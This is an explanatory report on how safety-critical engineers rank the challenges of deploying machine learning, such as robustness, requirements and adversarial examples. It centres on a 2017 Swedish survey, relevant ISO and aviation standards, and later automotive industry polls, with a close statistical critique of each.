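# Which challenges practitioners put first when deploying machine learning in safety-critical systems

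## What makes machine learning hard to deploy where failure can injure people

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people or cause serious damage. Examples include aircraft flight controls, train brakes, nuclear shutdown systems, radiotherapy machines and many functions of an ordinary car. Engineers have developed strict and effective methods for building such systems over several decades. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, puts the 2022 fatality risk on commercial jets at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

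Machine learning came from outside safety-critical engineering. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet recognised objects in photographs far better than any earlier method, and engineers soon wanted the same ability in vehicles and machines. A machine learning component learns its behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules. It can do things nobody knows how to program directly, such as detecting a pedestrian in a camera image, but several assumptions behind established safety methods do not hold for it. Practitioners, the people who build, test, manage or assure safety-critical systems, have to decide which of the resulting problems to tackle first.

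### The animal-detection camera

Take a car with a forward-facing camera and a neural network that must detect animals on the road. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, describe workshops with Swedish automotive experts in which they used this example, because "robust" had come to mean little more than "something you can trust". For each image the network either signals an animal or stays silent, and the road either has an animal on it or does not. That gives four outcomes, which engineers lay out in a confusion matrix:

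| | Detector signals an animal | Detector stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Animal on the road** | True positive: the car brakes in time | False negative (a miss): the car may hit the animal |
| **Empty road** | False positive (a false alarm): the car may brake hard for nothing, and the vehicle behind may run into it | True negative: the car drives on |

Many conventional systems are designed to fail safely. For example, a train's air brakes clamp on if they lose pressure. A car's camera-based detector has no equivalent safe failure, because both missing a hazard and reacting to a false alarm can hurt someone. The detector usually computes a score, and engineers choose the threshold above which the car reacts. Lowering that threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

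Even a low error rate can produce frequent false alarms, because nearly all images show an empty road. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a false alarm on one image in 10,000 would mean three or four an hour. Designers can require several detections in a row before the car brakes, but then it brakes later.

### How engineers show that a conventional system is safe

Engineers treat safety as a matter of degree. They define risk as a combination of how often a harm would occur and how severe it would be, and they try to reduce it below the level that society tolerates. Suppose the braking function used only a radar and a hand-written rule to brake if the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds.

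The team starts with a hazard analysis, listing what could go wrong (the car fails to brake, or brakes without cause). Under ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, the team then rates how often the situation arises, how well the driver could control it and how bad the outcome could be. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with the strictest development rules at level D.

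For each hazard, the team writes checkable requirements, such as a maximum delay between the radar reading and the braking command. Programmers implement the requirements, colleagues review the source code against them, and testers run the code while a tool records which statements and branches are executed. A branch that no test reaches points to a missing test or to code without a purpose. Finally, the team assembles the analyses, reviews and test results into a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is tolerable, and an assessor examines it.

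All of this depends on traceability, which means that a person can trace a hazard to the requirement that addresses it, then to the lines of code that implement the requirement, and then to the tests that exercised those lines.

### Where the learned component does not fit

Machine learning changes little about hazard analysis, since hitting a moose is the same hazard whatever software processes the image. The difficulty begins with how often the detector will fail. The National Academies point out that a 5 percent error rate is excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, whereas critical subsystems can reach failure rates below 10⁻⁹ with current practice. The comparison is loose, because ImageNet error rates are measured per picture, while safety engineers count failures of a whole subsystem, and a car receives many pictures of the same moose. But the gap is so wide that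 the National Academies consider it essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone, and they want the rest of the system designed on the assumption that perception will sometimes be wrong.

The next difficulty is specifying requirements. Nobody can define what a deer looks like in terms of pixel values, which is why a neural network is needed. A collection of labelled images therefore replaces the written specification, and it always has gaps. If it contains few images of animals at night, the component in effect has no specification for night. The images can also contain misleading patterns. The National Academies mention a classifier for bears and dogs that relied on snow in the background, and an animal detector could rely on forest edges in the same way.

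Code review loses most of its value for a neural network because the code that runs the network is generic. It multiplies, adds and passes results to the next layer. Whether the network detects a deer depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, and a modern network may have hundreds of millions of them. An inspector can therefore approve every line of code without learning whether the network detects deer. Full test coverage also proves almost nothing and is easy to reach, because a typical image network performs much the same operations on every picture, so a single test image may execute nearly all the code. The workshops of Borg and colleagues left open, among other questions, what sufficient coverage would mean for a neural network.

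Assessors have to rely on statistics, chiefly error rates on images that the team kept out of training. These rates indicate how a system will perform on the road only if the test images resemble what cars will meet there. The National Academies find that some of the assumptions involved cannot be checked before deployment, particularly the assumption that a system will recognise when a scene is unlike its training data. Retraining the network to correct a fault also changes its weights, so the earlier validation no longer applies. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) make this argument about fine-tuning in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes the same problem in aviation, where developers improve a model in repeated rounds but the standards call for documents and approvals in a fixed sequence.

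One safeguard is a safety cage, an independent monitor that hands control to a simpler, conventional function when the learned component may be unreliable. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a network that estimates how much charge a car battery holds. A conventional monitor measures voltage and temperature and blocks estimates that could lead to overheating. The paper adds that the monitor must be able to intervene in every failure mode of the network, or the network itself must meet some of the safety requirements. A simple circuit can check a battery's physical limits, but a monitor for a camera system that detects moose would have to detect unfamiliar images, which is also error-prone and usually requires more machine learning.

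*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with co-authors from Mercedes-Benz, MAN, Deutsche Bahn and Infineon, traces much of the difficulty to the open road rather than to machine learning. No developer can foresee everything a vehicle will encounter over its lifetime, whatever the technology, and a hand-written animal detector would also have to recognize a moose in fog. The problems the paper counts as specific to learned components include the opacity of the model, the properties of its dataset, and outputs that change sharply after slight changes in the input. This seems right, and it means that some of the challenges usually listed under machine learning would remain in a system without it.

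### Seven types of challenge

Borg and colleagues sorted the problems they found in the research literature into seven types as part of the Swedish research project SMILE. The definitions below follow theirs, but the camera examples are illustrations.

| Challenge | Meaning | Instance from the camera |
|---|---|---|
| State-space explosion | The number of possible inputs and situations grows too large to test exhaustively | Ten species, ten postures, twenty distances, ten kinds of light, ten of weather and twenty backgrounds make four million scenes, each with a single animal |
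| Robustness | Correct functioning despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions | Low sun washes out the image as a deer steps onto the road |
| Systems engineering | Integrating learned and conventional components, or developing them together | Braking software designed for a steady radar reading receives a score that jumps from image to image |
| Transparency | How far people can see why a model produced a given output | The car brakes on an empty road, and nobody can establish whether a bush, a shadow or a reflection triggered it |
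| Requirements specification | Stating what the learned component should do | Must the car brake for a hare? From what distance, and how often may it fail? |
| Test specification | Designing test cases and deciding what counts as a pass | A tester has an image of a fawn half hidden in grass and must decide which score is good enough |
| Adversarial attacks | Deliberate attempts to make the learned component fail | Someone fixes a printed pattern to a roadside post to make passing cars brake |

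The seven types of challenge overlap a good deal. If a system misses a moose at dusk, an engineer could attribute the failure to poor robustness, a requirement that never mentioned dusk, or a test set without evening images. Anyone asked to score the seven types separately has to decide alone where each one ends.

### Bad weather and attackers

"Robustness" without a qualifier refers to how well a system handles conditions that no attacker has chosen for their effect on it, such as rain on the lens, glare, fog or dirt degrading the image a detector receives.

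The same holds for distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies give three causes. The training data may leave out part of the intended environment, as when a detector trained on Swedish roads is sold in Australia, where there are kangaroos. Simulated training images may differ from real ones. The mix of cases may also change. For example, wild boar may be rare in the training set but the most common animal where a particular customer lives. A camera's mounting height can matter too, and the Swedish workshops discussed whether images from a car's camera could be used to train a detector for trucks.

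An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the model get it wrong. In a well-known demonstration, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a school bus makes AlexNet classify it as an ostrich, although people cannot tell the two pictures apart. The National Academies explain this by the number of pixels, since tiny changes to many of them can add up to a large one. In a simplified case, a detector's score is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values and each weight is either *m* or −*m*. Random noise that shifts each pixel up or down by ε moves the score by roughly ε*m*√*n*, because most of the shifts cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of every shift so that none cancel, which moves the score by ε*mn*. That is √*n* times as far, or 1,000 times for a one-megapixel image. Real networks are not weighted sums, but the calculation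 shows how a detector can tolerate sensor noise and still fail on an equally faint pattern that someone has designed.

Ordinary testing reveals little about attacks. Engineers can measure an animal detector's error rate in rain through test drives and use weather records to find how often it rains, but they have no record of how often someone will want to fool the detector. For attacks, they need a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do.

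Defences against attacks designed to fool machine learning models remain incomplete. Researchers have fooled vision systems with stickers. The National Academies reported in 2025 that accuracy under attack had not risen much above 70 percent on RobustBench, a public benchmark. Mathematical guarantees covered only restricted classes of attack and did not scale to large networks.

### What the standards cover

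For road vehicles, three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divide the work, and Skoglund and colleagues set out how they fit together:

- ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable or a programming error.
- ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken. A healthy camera pointed at a low sun is a typical case.
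- ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI systems and the models inside them, including the training data. A dataset with too few animals at night would fall here.

The animal camera needs all three standards. ISO/PAS 8800 is the newest. Ullrich and colleagues listed it as under development in November 2024, and in June 2025 Skoglund and colleagues described it as recently released. According to Nolte and colleagues, it presupposes that the manufacturer has already analysed the safety of the whole vehicle, but it offers no specific method for connecting that analysis to the network. An engineer still has to turn "do not hit large animals" into an accuracy target. Vehicle cybersecurity has a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

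As of early October 2026, aviation has no finished standard for machine learning. A joint committee formed in 2019 by two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, is drafting one, called ED-324/ARP6983. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the two bodies' slides for a US regulator's meeting, gave a target of June 2026. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, describes the standard as a draft, and the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with supporting material to follow by mid-2027.

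The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules in parallel. It published a first proposal on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, according to a conference paper by EASA (2026). The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual fields of aviation, and Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that it was planned for 2026.

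## The 2017 survey of engineers and managers in safety-critical industries

In the summer of 2017, Borg and colleagues asked people working on safety-critical systems to rate the importance of the seven challenges, from state-space explosion to adversarial attacks. The 49 respondents rated robustness highest and attacks slightly below everything else. The survey is small and nine years old, and ISO 26262 was then the only one of today's three ISO documents on road vehicle safety that existed. But respondents rated all seven challenges on the same scale, so the ratings can be compared directly.

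### Six workshops in Sweden

The survey came out of SMILE, a project that Sweden's innovation agency Vinnova paid for through a joint programme with the vehicle industry. The research institute RISE worked with the truck maker AB Volvo, the carmaker Volvo Cars and the engineering firms QRTech and Semcon. While researchers reviewed the literature, experts from the companies met monthly to discuss neural networks for perception, the part of a vehicle that interprets sensor data.

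*SMILE*, the project's public report (Englund, Borg and Duran, 2017), describes workshops in which researchers presented the papers they had found, outsiders gave talks, the companies explained what they needed, and the group planned a follow-up project. The report's summary and the later paper give the number of workshops as six, but the report's method section gives five. The project also held a joint workshop with ESPLANADE, a project on safety methods for autonomous vehicles, attended by 30 people from 13 partners.

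Participants heard interim results from the literature review at the fourth workshop and the final results at the sixth, so they knew which problems researchers considered important. The team had also chosen safety cages as its next topic and applied for funding on 13 June 2017, more than two weeks before the questionnaire opened. The workshops are good evidence of what Swedish vehicle engineers were struggling with at the time, but weaker evidence of how widely other engineers shared those concerns. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up rigour for relevance in this part of the work.

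Participants discussed robustness, verification and validation, and how to combine neural networks with conventional software. For the last of these, they favoured a safety cage that would intervene whenever an incoming image did not resemble the training data.

When discussing verification and validation, participants mostly raised questions. They asked whether a neural network is a software unit or a component under ISO 26262, and whether engineers can treat a misclassification as a hardware failure. The second question makes sense because a network that misreads a small share of images looks statistically more like unreliable hardware than like a programming error. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, whereas it treats software errors as design faults that careful development should prevent. Participants also wanted a formal or semi-formal notation for safety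 requirements, better tools than the immature ones they had built in-house, and automatic ways to generate test cases.

The published account of the workshops barely discusses attackers. It mentions adversarial examples once, in a remark that simulation might also show how sensitive a network is to them.

### What the participants meant by robustness

Robustness came up in most of the workshop discussions. Participants asked for an animal detector that neither misses animals nor raises false alarms at dusk, in rain or in sun glare. This is close to the formal definition of robustness from the engineering association IEEE.

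Participants also discussed how engineers designed their networks by trial and error, usually by adapting a well-known architecture to the problem. Training images had to match the intended use in many respects, including the camera's position, orientation and aperture, and the city and country of recording. Nobody knew the best mix of real and simulated images, and there was no agreed way to measure how closely a training set matched the roads where the vehicle would drive.

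Those are problems of design, data collection and measurement. An engineer could equally classify some of them as problems of requirements specification, because the training images stand in for a written specification, or of test specification. So a participant who then rated "robustness" as extremely important might have been thinking of glare, a dataset without moose, or whether anyone could trust the detector. Borg and colleagues recognized this ambiguity and called for a study of what the automotive industry means by "robustness".

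### The questionnaire and the people who answered it

The questionnaire was open online from 1 July to 31 August 2017. Borg and colleagues invited the project's extended network and advertised it in LinkedIn groups about developing safety-critical systems. They wanted software and systems engineers from any safety-critical field, in technical or managerial jobs, such as test managers, developers, architects, safety engineers and product managers.

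| | Respondents (of 49) |
|---|---|
| **Sector** | Automotive 20, aerospace 14, process industry 5, railway 5, government or military 3, remainder 2 |
| **Role** | System architect 17, product developer 10, manager 7, remainder 15 |
| **Region** | Europe 38, North America 7, remainder 4 |
| **Knowledge of machine learning** | None 8, basic awareness 25, able to build a model alone or with guidance 16, expert 0 |

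The survey's respondents were concentrated in Europe and in the car and aircraft industries. Only a seventh were managers. A third of respondents could build a machine learning model, a sixth knew nothing about machine learning, and none claimed to be an expert.

Before rating the challenges, respondents considered three statements about their organisations. Twenty-nine of the 49 agreed that using machine learning in safety-critical applications would be important to their organisation in future, and eight disagreed. The same number agreed that their organisation saw verification and validation of machine learning as particularly challenging, 20 of them strongly. Only ten thought their organisation was well prepared.

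### How they rated the seven challenges

Respondents rated each challenge "not at all", "slightly", "somewhat", "moderately" or "extremely" important, which the researchers treated as a scale from 1 to 5. They could also answer "I don't know" or leave the item blank, and both count as missing in the published table. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the mode is the most common answer. The last column is 49 minus the number of missing answers.

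| Challenge | Median | Mode | Missing | People who rated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 5 | 5 | 7 | 42 |
| Systems engineering | 4 | 5 | 8 | 41 |
| Requirements specification | 4 | 5 | 8 | 41 |
| Test specification | 4 | 5 | 10 | 39 |
| Transparency | 4 | 5 | 11 | 38 |
| State-space explosion | 4 | 5 | 12 | 37 |
| Adversarial attacks | 4 | 4 | 11 | 38 |

Twenty-nine people rated robustness "extremely important". Five other challenges had identical medians, and the most common answer for each was "extremely important", although no more than half of the people who rated the challenge chose it. For attacks, the most common answer was "moderately important". Borg and colleagues wrote that attacks appeared less urgent, "but the difference is minor".

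Judging by medians and modes alone, the gap between attacks and five other challenges could be as small as one vote. If 14 people rated attacks "moderately important" and 13 "extremely important", one person moving up would give attacks the same median and mode as the other five. The answer options may also have exaggerated small differences, because someone who thought a challenge was very important had to choose between "moderately" and "extremely".

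The peer-reviewed journal version of the paper appeared online on 31 January 2019. Borg and colleagues report the same counts and correlations in it as in the preprint. In both versions, they say they will discuss the main threats to the study's validity, but they don't do so in either.

### Which answers went together

The researchers also calculated Spearman rank correlations between the answers. A Spearman correlation, written ρ, compares how two questions order the same respondents. It is 1 if both questions put everyone in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Borg and colleagues called values above 0.3 weak, above 0.5 moderate and above 0.7 strong. (They labelled two different questions "Q4", so the descriptions are a safer guide than the numbering.)

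| Pair of answers | ρ |
|---|---|
| Importance of state-space explosion, and of transparency | 0.91 |
| Importance of requirements specification, and of test specification | 0.71 |
| Own knowledge of machine learning, and importance of transparency | 0.61 |
| Organisation's preparedness, and importance of systems engineering | 0.57 |
| Own knowledge of machine learning, and importance of state-space explosion | 0.54 |
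| Own knowledge of machine learning, and its importance to the organisation | 0.53 |
| Organisation's preparedness, and promise of process guidelines as a solution | 0.37 |

A correlation of 0.91 is very high for two single questions on a five-point scale. Respondents hardly distinguished between state-space explosion and transparency, and only partly distinguished between requirements and testing. The seven ratings therefore represent fewer than seven separate opinions.

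Respondents who knew more about machine learning rated transparency and state-space explosion higher. The paper suggests that non-experts find these two problems hard to grasp. Whether or not that is the reason, a sample with more machine learning specialists would probably have rated both higher, perhaps as high as robustness. The paper reports no comparable link between expertise and the ratings for attacks.

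Their interpretation of the preparedness result is less well supported. They suggest that organisations with more mature machine learning have moved past individual problems and now concentrate on fitting the components into whole systems. But the data are individual employees' impressions of their employers, and only ten respondents thought their employer was prepared.

The weakest correlation in the table, 0.37, could easily be due to chance. The 16 sets of answers (knowledge of machine learning, the three general statements, the seven challenges and five proposed solutions) form 120 possible pairs. With about 41 people answering, around two of those pairs would reach 0.37 or beyond even if nothing were related. A correlation of 0.57 is very unlikely to occur by chance.

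Missing answers could also have inflated some correlations, and the authors do not explain how they handled them. Suppose "I don't know" is coded as zero, the same 11 people give that answer to two questions, and the other 38 split evenly between 4 and 5 on each question, with no relation between their two ratings. The correlation over all 49 people would be about 0.6, even though the ratings of those 38 people are unrelated. State-space explosion and transparency did have many missing answers, 12 and 11. But attacks also had 11, and no similar correlation is reported for it, so this may not be what happened.

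### What they wrote in their own words

Near the end, the questionnaire asked for comments on a result of the project's literature review. The review had found that researchers' proposed solutions most often addressed transparency, followed by state-space explosion. Of the sixteen people who commented, eight had expected something different, seven agreed and one did neither.

Some of those who disagreed considered robustness or requirements specification more important. Others named problems outside the list of seven. An automotive respondent pointed to uncertainty in sensor data, and someone in the process industry mentioned the knowledge gap between companies and their regulators. Three people wrote that the main problem was non-determinism, meaning the behaviour of a learned system cannot be predicted exactly.

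People from the car and railway industries were among those who agreed that the most pressing problem was the enormous variety of situations a vehicle can meet. An automotive researcher connected this problem to transparency, since a system that nobody can test exhaustively needs to be open to analysis. An automotive architect thought the number of situations would not be the main difficulty, because any autonomous vehicle would have to stay within "guard rails", much like a safety cage. A railway tester cared most about being able to trace the cause of a failure.

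In one reported comment, an automotive developer argued that a wider range of possible inputs creates a larger attack surface, meaning more places where an attacker could attempt an attack. Borg and colleagues were unsure whether the developer meant adversarial examples or ordinary hacking.

Seven people added closing remarks. An aerospace manager recalled that engineers had worked with simpler neural networks 30 years earlier, and thought they should respond to machine learning by designing systems that can cope when a classifier is wrong. Another respondent stressed how conservative safety engineering is and called machine learning the "end of predictability".

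The comments are more varied than the medians in the table. People in the same industry disagreed about which problem was most important, and the questionnaire did not cover some of their main concerns.

### How far 49 answers can support a ranking

Twenty-nine of 49 is 59 percent. Another 49 people from the same industries would have given a somewhat different figure, and a confidence interval shows roughly how different. The Wilson interval suits small samples. For a share *p* among *n* answers it extends by a half-width on either side of a centre:

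centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, *p* = 0.592 and *n* = 49, the interval has a centre of 0.585 and a half-width of 0.133, so it runs from about 45 to 72 percent. Because this range includes values below and above 50 percent, the survey doesn't establish whether most practitioners would call robustness extremely important.

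But seven of the 49 gave robustness no rating. Among the 42 who did, 69 percent rated it extremely important, with an interval from about 54 to 81 percent, which is stronger evidence of a majority. Using all 49 counts an "I don't know" as a judgment that robustness was not extremely important. Using only the 42 assumes that the other seven would have answered much like them, and neither assumption is obviously right.

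Robustness's lead over the other challenges is harder to judge. Forty-one people rated requirements specification, and the median was 4, so at most 20 of them can have called it extremely important. Twenty would be 49 percent, with an interval from about 34 to 64 percent, which overlaps with the interval for robustness. This overlap doesn't settle the comparison because largely the same people rated both challenges, so the result depends on how many gave the top rating to one and not the other.

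Testing whether robustness really ranks above requirements would take each respondent's answers, because the published figures fit both a convincing lead and an unconvincing one. Suppose everyone rated both challenges, and 29 people called robustness extremely important while 20 said the same of requirements. If 12 people gave the top rating only to robustness and 3 only to requirements, most researchers would accept that robustness leads, since a split at least that uneven would come up only about 4 times in 100 if the two challenges were level. If those numbers were 16 and 7, the totals would be the same, but a split at least that uneven would come up about 9 times in 100, and most researchers would not be convinced.

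Differences between industries are even harder to establish. If 12 of the 20 automotive respondents had called robustness extremely important, the 95 percent Wilson interval would run from 39 to 78 percent. The railway and process industries had five respondents each, too few for any percentage to mean much.

### Missing answers

Everyone responded to the three statements about their organisation, but between 7 and 12 people left each challenge unrated. Of 343 possible ratings, 67 are missing, nearly one in five. The medians are therefore based on partly different groups of people. The median of 5 for robustness is based on 42 ratings, and the median of 4 for state-space explosion is based on 37.

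Robustness would keep its median of 5 however the seven people who skipped it had answered, because 29 of the 49 respondents rated it extremely important. The other medians are less certain. Up to 18 people may have rated state-space explosion extremely important, and if the 12 who skipped it had all done the same, the total would have been 30 and the median 5. That is an extreme case, and someone who does not recognise a term is unlikely to consider it extremely important. But if respondents skipped attacks or state-space explosion because they did not know enough about them, the figures leave out the people whose priorities might change once somebody explained the problem.

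### The ceiling

The highest possible rating was 5, and respondents used the top of the scale for almost everything, which produced a ceiling effect. An engineer who rated requirements a 5 could not rate robustness higher, even if they considered it more important.

Rating everything highly was reasonable. Anyone who builds train brakes would be reluctant to call testing "slightly important", and respondents could give every problem a high rating without deciding how to use a limited budget or a limited number of engineers. The ratings are therefore good evidence that practitioners took all seven problems seriously, including attacks, but much weaker evidence of which problem a team would tackle first.

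### Who was likely to answer

Borg and colleagues used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to reach and willing to take part. A Wilson interval covers only the chance variation in random sampling, so it does not account for some kinds of people being more likely than others to fill in the form.

Differences in who responds can distort the result considerably. Suppose half of all practitioners consider robustness extremely important, and they are one and a half times as likely to respond as the other half. They would then give 60 percent of the answers, close to the survey's 59 percent. Nobody can calculate a response rate to check this, because the number of people who saw the LinkedIn advertisements is unknown.

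Some respondents were connected to a project where robustness had come up repeatedly in workshops. Recruitment also targeted people in safety-critical development. None of the example job titles is a security role, and most security specialists don't spend their time in a LinkedIn group for safety engineers. People who defend vehicles against hacking might well have rated attacks higher. The 2017 ratings are best read as the views of safety-minded systems and software engineers, mainly in Europe, who were interested enough in machine learning to answer.

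### What the labels did

The seven labels describe different kinds of things. Robustness and transparency are qualities everybody wants, test specification is a task, and an adversarial attack is one way a system can fail. People can easily agree that a desirable quality is extremely important, but when judging a particular threat they may also consider how likely it is.

The labels also differ in breadth, which can change the ranking even when opinions stay the same. Suppose 100 engineers each name their main worry, and 20 name bad weather, 18 unfamiliar scenes, 12 dirty sensors, 26 unclear requirements and 24 attacks. If the questionnaire groups weather, scenes and sensors as "robustness", that label ranks first with 50 and attacks rank last of three. If it lists them separately, attacks rank second of five. Ratings do not add up quite like this, but a broad label still has an advantage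 because each person can rate it by the part that worries them most.

The robustness and attack categories overlap. A sticker that makes a network misread a road sign is an attack, and it is also an invalid input, which the definition of robustness includes. Some respondents may have given robustness a 5 because they feared such stickers. The published ratings list the challenges only by name, so it is unclear how much explanation respondents saw.

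Interviews don't restrict answers to a fixed list, but the answers can be hard to match to a survey's categories. *On Improving Validity of Deep Neural Networks in Safety Critical Applications*, a thesis that includes interviews about using neural networks in safety-critical industry, names traceability and the measurement of quality as the main issue. It explains that deep learning lacks proper descriptions of how to design test cases and training datasets and how to describe a model's robustness. That issue would fall under at least three challenges on the 2017 list. The thesis did not repeat the survey, and its finding neither confirms nor contradicts the survey's ranking of challenges.

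### Forcing a choice

One way to reduce tied ratings is best-worst scaling, in which respondents see a few items at a time and pick the most and least important. An item's score is the number of times respondents picked it as most important minus the number of times they picked it as least important.

Three hypothetical engineers all rate robustness, requirements specification, test specification and adversarial attacks as "extremely important". Every item gets a 5, so the ratings don't rank them. Each engineer then sees the four possible groups of three items and picks the most and least important item in each. Engineer A would put robustness first, then requirements, testing and attacks. A therefore picks robustness as most important in all three groups where it appears, for a score of +3, and requirements in the remaining group. A picks attacks as least important three times and testing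 once. Engineer B would put requirements first, then robustness, testing and attacks. Engineer C would put robustness first, then testing, attacks and requirements.

| | Engineer A | Engineer B | Engineer C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | +3 | +1 | +3 | +7 |
| Requirements specification | +1 | +3 | −3 | +1 |
| Test specification | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Adversarial attacks | −3 | −3 | −1 | −7 |

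Items that had tied at 5 are now up to 14 points apart. The table also shows that the engineers disagree sharply about requirements, which was not visible in the three identical ratings.

Comparing every pair of challenges would have been practical in the 2017 survey. The seven challenges can be arranged in seven groups of three so that each pair appears together exactly once. A respondent who picks the most and least important challenge in a group has ranked all three, so seven short questions would have covered all 21 pairs. The actual questionnaire asked for seven ratings.

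Forced choices add noise because someone who considers two problems equally important has to pick one anyway. Someone who has never heard of adversarial examples can only guess unless the form allows "I don't know". The broad meaning of "robustness" would cause as much trouble as before. The scores are also purely relative, so attacks would get −7 whether the three engineers considered them trivial or deadly. A researcher who wants to know both the order and the seriousness of the problems has to collect ratings as well.

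## What later surveys and interviews found in road vehicles, aviation and rail

Later studies of cars, aircraft and trains asked different questions from the 2017 survey, often of people in different jobs. Only a yearly poll of car software developers had respondents choose between attacks and other concerns, and security ranked second of six in its 2025 edition. In the interviews and the aviation survey, participants discussed attackers only when one of them raised the subject unprompted.

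### A forced ranking in the car industry

Perforce's *2025 State of Automotive Software Development Report* (2025) is based on a survey of more than 650 automotive development professionals. Perforce runs the survey each year with Automotive IQ and the Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source software. The company sells software development tools, including static analysis, which checks source code for errors without running it. One survey question listed six concerns about AI in vehicle development.

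| Concern | Highest category | Second-highest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe decision-making by AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous vehicles | 49% | 27% | 76% |
| Avoiding vulnerabilities and cyberattacks as advanced AI comes in | 26% | 37% | 63% |
| Time to market, including avoiding recalls and delays | 11% | 19% | 30% |
| Development costs | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Accurate predictive maintenance, and the quality of AI-written code (two concerns, added together) | 4% | 7% | 11% |

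Respondents to the Perforce survey almost certainly ranked the six concerns, so the 49 percent are people who put safe decision-making first. Perforce labels the categories from "extremely concerning" to "not concerning", as if respondents had rated each concern separately, but the chart's title includes the word "ranked", and the shares in each category add up to about 100 percent across the six concerns. Separate ratings would not normally do that, because respondents could call both safety and security extremely concerning.

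About 60 percent of respondents ranked the quality of AI-written code last, a position labelled "not concerning". Perforce found this interesting because quality was the industry's leading concern overall, and suggested that respondents might assume AI improves code. A simpler explanation is that something has to come last in a ranking, so a developer could worry a great deal about AI-written code and still put it sixth.

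If this was a ranking, at least 49 percent of the developers surveyed placed safe decision-making above security, meaning vulnerabilities and cyberattacks, and at least 26 percent did the reverse. The remaining quarter put something else first and could have ranked either of the two higher.

That looks very different from 2017, when attacks received slightly lower ratings than the six other challenges. Much of the difference could come from the options each survey offered. The 2017 questionnaire divided safety work into robustness, requirements, testing and other challenges, whereas Perforce had a single item for safe AI decisions and a list made up mostly of commercial concerns. An engineer with the same views could rank attacks fourth in 2017, behind robustness, requirements and testing, and second on Perforce's list.

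"Security" in the Perforce poll also covers much more than adversarial examples. When asked about their biggest software security challenge, 39 percent of respondents chose meeting regulations that require cybersecurity approval, and 30 percent chose enforcing secure coding practices. Some 46 percent said that a code vulnerability had affected their organisation at least once. These are ordinary software problems, so respondents could have ranked security second without knowing about adversarial examples.

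Perforce markets its tools for both safety and security, so it has no obvious commercial reason to favor either. A bigger limitation is that its survey respondents could not choose training data, distribution shift or robustness to bad weather, which are the problems that distinguish a learned component from other vehicle software.

### Changes between editions

Respondents to the same poll also named their biggest concern in automotive software and technology development as a whole. In 2025, 29 percent chose quality, 28 percent safety, 22 percent security, 10 percent team productivity and 8 percent testing. A year earlier, 25 percent had chosen security and 22 percent safety. Perforce suggests that growing concern about AI may explain why safety overtook security.

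The figures are too close to give much confidence in that explanation. Perforce (2024) reported nearly 600 respondents for the earlier edition, so a three-point lead is about 18 people if everyone answered. If the two concerns were equally common, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. Safety's six-point lead in 2025 is harder to attribute to chance, but the mix of respondents also matters. Perforce added Asia-Pacific respondents in 2024 and said this was why quality came top that year. In the 2025 edition, respondents in Europe and the UK still put safety ahead of quality.

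The figure for testing is low partly because the survey's categories overlapped. When asked to describe their quality concerns, 27 percent of respondents said that their testing was not exhaustive and that they had no time to do more. Only excessively complex code was a more common concern, at 28 percent. A developer with too little time for testing could therefore have chosen either "quality" or "testing" as the biggest concern.

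Perforce's *2026 State of Automotive Software Development Report* (2026) surveyed more than 450 people. Quality again came first, with 27 percent, followed by safety and then security. In its announcement, Perforce (2026) said that 54 percent were concerned about the safety of AI in vehicle development and 41 percent about its security. It described the safety concern as being about safe decision-making by AI algorithms in autonomous vehicles, which closely matches the top option in 2025.

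The announcement does not include the survey question, so it is unclear what the 41 percent measures. If both figures are shares of respondents who ranked a concern first, only 5 percent ranked anything else first, compared with 25 percent in 2025. The 41 percent seems more likely to be the share who ranked security second, which would be close to the 37 percent in 2025 and would leave the order unchanged. If respondents rated each concern separately in 2026, neither figure can be compared with the 2025 results.

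Many of these respondents were also judging AI without having it in their own products. In the 2026 poll, 71 percent said they used AI in product design, but only 45 percent said it was part of the end product. Perforce also reports that 44 percent named verification and validation as their most time-consuming activities, and that 36 percent struggled to meet safety requirements and prove they had met them. Those answers fit the complaints from the Swedish workshops, although they also apply to conventional software.

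### Training data and monitors

Interviews give a better idea of what practitioners might mean by a phrase like "safe decision-making". Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people about machine learning in critical systems for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023). The interviewees worked in car manufacturing, automated driving, telecommunications, industrial cameras and connected devices, and included a functional safety manager, a requirements engineer and several developers. Two were academics who had previously worked with machine learning in industry.

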